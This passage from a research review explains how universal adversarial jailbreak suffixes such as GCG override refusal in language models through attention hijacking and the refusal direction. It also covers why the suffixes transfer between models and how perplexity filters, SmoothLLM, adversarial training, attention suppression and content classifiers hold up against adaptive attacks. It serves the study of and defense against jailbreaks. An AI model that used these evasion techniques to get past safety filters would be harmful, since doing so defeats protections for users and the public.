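| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
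|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity matters more. On Qwen, the coefficients imply a success rate of about 3% when the request and suffix are average on all three measures. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises that rate to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

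The evidence for orthogonal shift is weaker. Orthogonal shift alone correlates with higher success on all four models, but its coefficient becomes negative on two of them when the regression includes the other measures. Suffixes with a large push probably tend to cause large changes of every kind, which would make the shift look more important than it is.

Whether a suffix works on a new request depends little on how similar that request is in meaning to the one the suffix was made for. In a separate regression, similarity raised the odds of success on every model but explained less than 5% of the variation. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for and worked on others. This fits the finding by Meade and colleagues that suffixes made with AdvBench requests worked about as well on most other benchmarks.

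### How the two explanations may fit together

Hijacking and the push away from refusal may be two steps in the same process. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests, giving it each request alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the requests alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, its activation dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests.

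They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to it, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. On this account, the suffix draws attention away from the request, so less of the refusal signal reaches the end of the prompt and the model starts to comply. This could work for almost any request because refusal depends on much the same direction whatever the topic.

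The evidence linking the two steps comes from one suffix and one small model. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffixes contributed to the attention output but left the relation to previously identified directions for future research. Ball and colleagues measured the directions but not the attention. A direct test would measure both hijacking strength and suffix push for the same suffixes, which neither group reports.

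It is also unclear whether the suffix keeps the model from detecting harm or only from refusing. Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which adversarial suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if a model detects harm in one step and produces a refusal in another, and the suffix interferes only with the second.

Experiments that strengthened each mechanism give causal evidence that both contribute to the jailbreaks. Correlations alone couldn't show this, since a suffix might produce the internal changes and the harmful answer separately. When the researchers made the suffix search favor hijacking, the success rate on Gemma2-2B rose from 11% to 21%. Favoring suffix push raised it from 1.4% to 2.1% on Llama 3.2. Suppressing hijacking lowered the success rate and can also serve as a defense.

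The evidence that refusal connectivity matters is weaker. Ball and colleagues reworded requests without changing their meaning and found that versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

These suffix experiments all used models of at most about 13 billion parameters. The refusal direction also exists in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so that part of the explanation may well extend to larger models. No one has proved that suffixes act on it the same way in those models or in current commercial ones.

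### Why some suffixes work on other models

Research on image recognition offers one possible explanation for why a suffix that exploits the internal workings of one model can also work on another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that do help predict what a picture shows but that an attacker can reverse with a change too small for people to notice. Different models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an attack on one can work on others.

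To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, such as a dog for a cat. They labeled each picture with the mistaken class and trained a new model on the results. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model still classified 44% of unaltered test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10% right. The alterations must therefore have contained useful information about the classes. When the researchers repeated the training with five model designs, attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the altered pictures.

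The SNLI triggers fit this idea well, since "nobody" predicts contradiction in that dataset. For adversarial suffixes, the idea is still only an analogy. In tests by Meade and colleagues, GCG suffixes mostly didn't transfer to other models, though they should transfer widely if models trained on similar internet text shared many such weaknesses.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide direct evidence from language models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tried more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts of many kinds on 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by checking how often both represented the same prompts as close neighbors, using 10,000 harmless prompts. In every very similar pair, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other fairly well. Some less similar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity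 seems to help transfer but not to be necessary for it.

Models can become similar when one is trained on another's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for their high success rate on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. They proposed training imitations of other commercial models to see whether attacks developed on the imitations would transfer better to the originals.

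Angell and colleagues ran a version of this test with open models. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. This made the models more similar, raising one pair's similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the original in all three pairs, and this held for both GCG suffixes and existing jailbreaks. The training data included none of the original model's answers to harmful requests, so the relevant similarities must have come from training on the harmless ones.

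The experiment shows that imitation can increase transfer, but not that it caused the 2023 results. The success rates are mixed evidence. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so if imitation explained the transfer, the suffixes should work better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. The transferred suffixes in HarmBench did help far more on GPT-3.5, but the better suffix made only with Vicuna did equally well on both.

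Transfer also depends on how easy the target model is to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. They describe Llama 3.2 as more strongly aligned, so suffixes that succeed on it may have to be more powerful. But Qwen was also much easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes, which alone could explain the difference. For transfer to Qwen, suffix push again had the largest coefficient, at 1.34. Transfer to Llama 3.2 had too few successes for the regression to show any significant effect.

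## Which defenses stop universal suffixes

Most adversarial suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defense is to reject gibberish before it reaches the model. Developers can also alter the prompt, retrain the model, weaken the suffix's influence inside the model, or check its output. Most of these defenses stop ordinary GCG suffixes, but adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defense, are much harder to stop.

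### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The filter takes the probability that the model gave each token, given the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Some filters score a prompt in short windows and reject it if any window's perplexity is too high, because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is (180 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 200 = 3.6, which gives a perplexity of about 37. Without the suffix it would be about 20, so the difference is small enough to miss. A 20-token window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity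 of about 8,100.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters on five open models, one that scores the whole prompt and one that scores ten-token windows. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes, and the windowed filter caught all of them. But on average the whole-prompt filter also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. Jain and colleagues consider that too many for a filter that simply rejects prompts, and suggest using the filters to select prompts for further checks.

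Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, adding perplexity to the loss so that GCG would favor strings that were both effective and fluent. GCG had trouble finding such strings. When they weighted perplexity as heavily as they could without the attack losing all effect, almost all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens raised that share to 32%, so at most a third of those attacks could have both passed the filter and worked. They attributed this to weak search methods for text and warned that those methods might improve.

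A year later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) got a very different result in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They trained three models never to write the word "purple" and then tried to elicit it, so failures were unambiguous. A whole-prompt perplexity filter stopped every ordinary GCG suffix, but adaptive attacks succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Nearly all the adaptive prompts had lower perplexity than any natural question, so no threshold could have separated the two. Kim and colleagues didn't test a windowed filter, which might have caught the gibberish still in these prompts.

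Windowed perplexity filters offer less protection against fluent suffixes. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) produced suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG. They tested them on 13 open models with two defenses, a whole-prompt perplexity filter and the Llama Guard 3 classifier applied to the model's reply. The table gives average success rates in percent. Each attack used eight suffixes and counted as successful if any of them worked.

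| Defense | GCG suffixes | Fluent suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 76.9 |
| Perplexity filter on the prompt | 1.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the reply | 8.5 | 17.5 |

The perplexity filter nearly eliminated the GCG attack but had almost no effect on the fluent one. Llama Guard blocked a similar share of replies for both, because it classified the content of the reply, not the style of the suffix. The fluent suffixes still succeeded about twice as often as GCG against Llama Guard, probably because the eight suffixes tended to fail on different requests. With one suffix each and no defense, both methods had success rates of about 31%.

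The filter also does not stop jailbreaks that people write by hand. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) reports an audit that included a windowed perplexity detector. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, mostly role-plays and invented scenarios, and scored them for six open models at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Because the records reuse the same 100 prompts, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. None of the prompts had an adversarial suffix, so the audit doesn't contradict the filter's earlier success against GCG. It does mean that an attacker stopped by a perplexity filter can easily switch to handwritten prompts.

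### Editing the prompt

GCG suffixes are fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in every copy, and runs the model on all of them. A checker labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user gets one of the answers with the majority label. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, so the defense doesn't require detecting or locating a suffix first.

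Suppose, using invented numbers, that each edited copy independently has a 20% chance of producing a jailbroken answer. With ten copies, the attack succeeds only if at least six answers are jailbroken, so the vote lowers its chance of success to about 0.6%. But the vote helps the attacker if the edits barely disturb the jailbreak. If each copy has an 80% chance, the chance of a jailbroken majority is about 97%.

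When the defense randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of each prompt, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. The main drawback is that the model has to answer every prompt several times. Two copies provide much of the benefit, with success rates of 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The edits also make ordinary prompts harder to read. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%.

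Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defense and found that adaptive suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. GCG needs gradients, which it can't compute through random edits and a vote, so they optimized the adaptive suffixes against an approximation of the defense. A closer approximation, or a search that doesn't use gradients, might have produced a stronger attack.

SmoothLLM gave no overall protection against the fluent prompts in the 2026 audit. Their average success rate across the six models was 13% without it and 15% with it. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the rate rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that SmoothLLM's noise disturbs the wording the model has learned to refuse but leaves the meaning of the request intact. The rise on Phi-4 is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but it could still be chance because they compared 30 combinations of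 model and defense without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Paraphrasing changes the prompt more thoroughly. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt before Vicuna received it, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, depending on the model. In the "purple" experiments, it stopped almost every ordinary suffix, but adaptive attacks succeeded 62% to 90% of the time.

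### Training against suffixes

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to refuse them. But a full GCG search for each string is far too slow to repeat at every training step.

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and improves them as the model changes. Each training step has three parts:

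1. The program draws eight strings from the pool and runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model.
2. It adjusts the model to make the compliant opening less probable after these strings and a refusal more probable.
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, to keep it useful.

Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. Training a model with seven billion parameters for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight high-end processors.

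GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the two smaller Llama 2 models. GCG searched for new suffixes against the trained model, so this result is stronger evidence than a test with old suffixes would be. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a standard chat model built on the same base scored 6.5. Their training also differed in other ways, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap.

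R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as those where a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack at once.

Training on a fixed set of suffixes seems to give weaker protection. Kim and colleagues trained their "purple" models on ten GCG suffixes. The retrained models resisted all the new suffixes made against their earlier versions, but attacks found by searching against the retrained models succeeded more than 90% of the time. The training did make the search harder. On one model, it took a suffix of 300 tokens and 2,300 rounds, compared with 100 tokens and 500 rounds before.

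Li and Liu found that the protection from training on suffixes can depend on the model. They trained two models on four of their fluent suffixes and held back four others. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the held-back suffixes still worked on 63.8% of requests, and a new search found others that worked nearly as well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the held-back suffixes worked on 1.5% of requests, and a new search found none that worked. This larger model also refused only 1.7% of harmless requests. Li and Liu used a single training setup, so they don't claim this protection is general.

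### Suppressing attention hijacking

The evidence that suffixes work by dominating attention at the template tokens suggests a more targeted defense. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* ranks all the attention contributions from the user's text to those tokens by attention weight, then scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their normal size. This requires no training and applies the same rule to every prompt, with or without a suffix.

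They tested it on about 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, and roughly 60% of these worked on the undefended model. The table shows the effect, in percent, on three small open models. AlpacaEval rates answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
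| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

Suppression lowers scores on ordinary tasks by at most about two points, which compares well with paraphrasing or SmoothLLM. But it stops fewer attacks than they do, and on Llama 3.1 more than a third of the attacks that succeeded without it still worked. The researchers also used a fixed set of suffixes, made without regard to the defense. An attacker who searched against a model with suppression switched on might find suffixes that need less hijacking or spread it over more of the prompt.

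### How much an attacker should know

Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and fixed-suffix training all gave near-perfect protection in the first test but very little once the attacker adapted. Later research suggests that this problem is widespread. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks that AI agents designed in *Claudini* also defeated defenses that had resisted older methods better.

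Researchers disagree about how much knowledge an adaptive test should give the attacker. Jain and colleagues think that full white-box access is too strict a standard, because someone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and doesn't need a suffix. They think it is more realistic to assume that the developer keeps the model and its filters secret, and they value any defense that greatly increases the computing an attacker needs. Kim and colleagues reply that secrecy often fails in machine learning because attacks made on one model frequently transfer to others.

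GCG suffixes transfer poorly to recent commercial models, which gives some support to Jain and colleagues. But their argument about compute looks weaker than it did in 2023. Li and Liu found eight fluent suffixes in about two minutes on one processor, whereas they estimate that a single universal GCG suffix takes more than five hours.

### Classifiers that judge the content

Output filters have one advantage over input defenses, because they look for the harm itself instead of signs of an attack. In the "purple" experiments, an answer counted as a failure if it contained that word, so a filter that rejected every answer containing it would have stopped every attack.

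Real harm has no such simple definition, so a filter has to rely on a classifier, which can miss harmful outputs and block harmless ones. A classifier that is good at scoring attacks can still block too many harmless answers to be usable as a filter. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's attack-scoring classifier to filter a Llama 2 model's outputs, it rejected 64.3% of the model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

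*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models at commercial scale. The system covers only requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, and attackers could get past the second by making a harmful reply look innocent when read alone. The new version classifies the prompt and reply together while the model is still writing.

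The system works in two stages to save computing power. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, screens every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go on to the second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier version. It also used less than a fortieth of the computing power of a design that ran a larger classifier on every conversation.

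Anthropic tested its systems with red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. They looked for what the paper calls universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a field. Such a strategy need not be a fixed string, so this was not a direct test of adversarial suffixes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, no one found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Against the earlier version, red-teamers had found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions with at least half that detail, after an average of 27 hours.

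Evading a classifier can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the reply. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two jailbreaks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

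The red-teamers did not break the final system, which is encouraging but not conclusive. They had also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty program later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.
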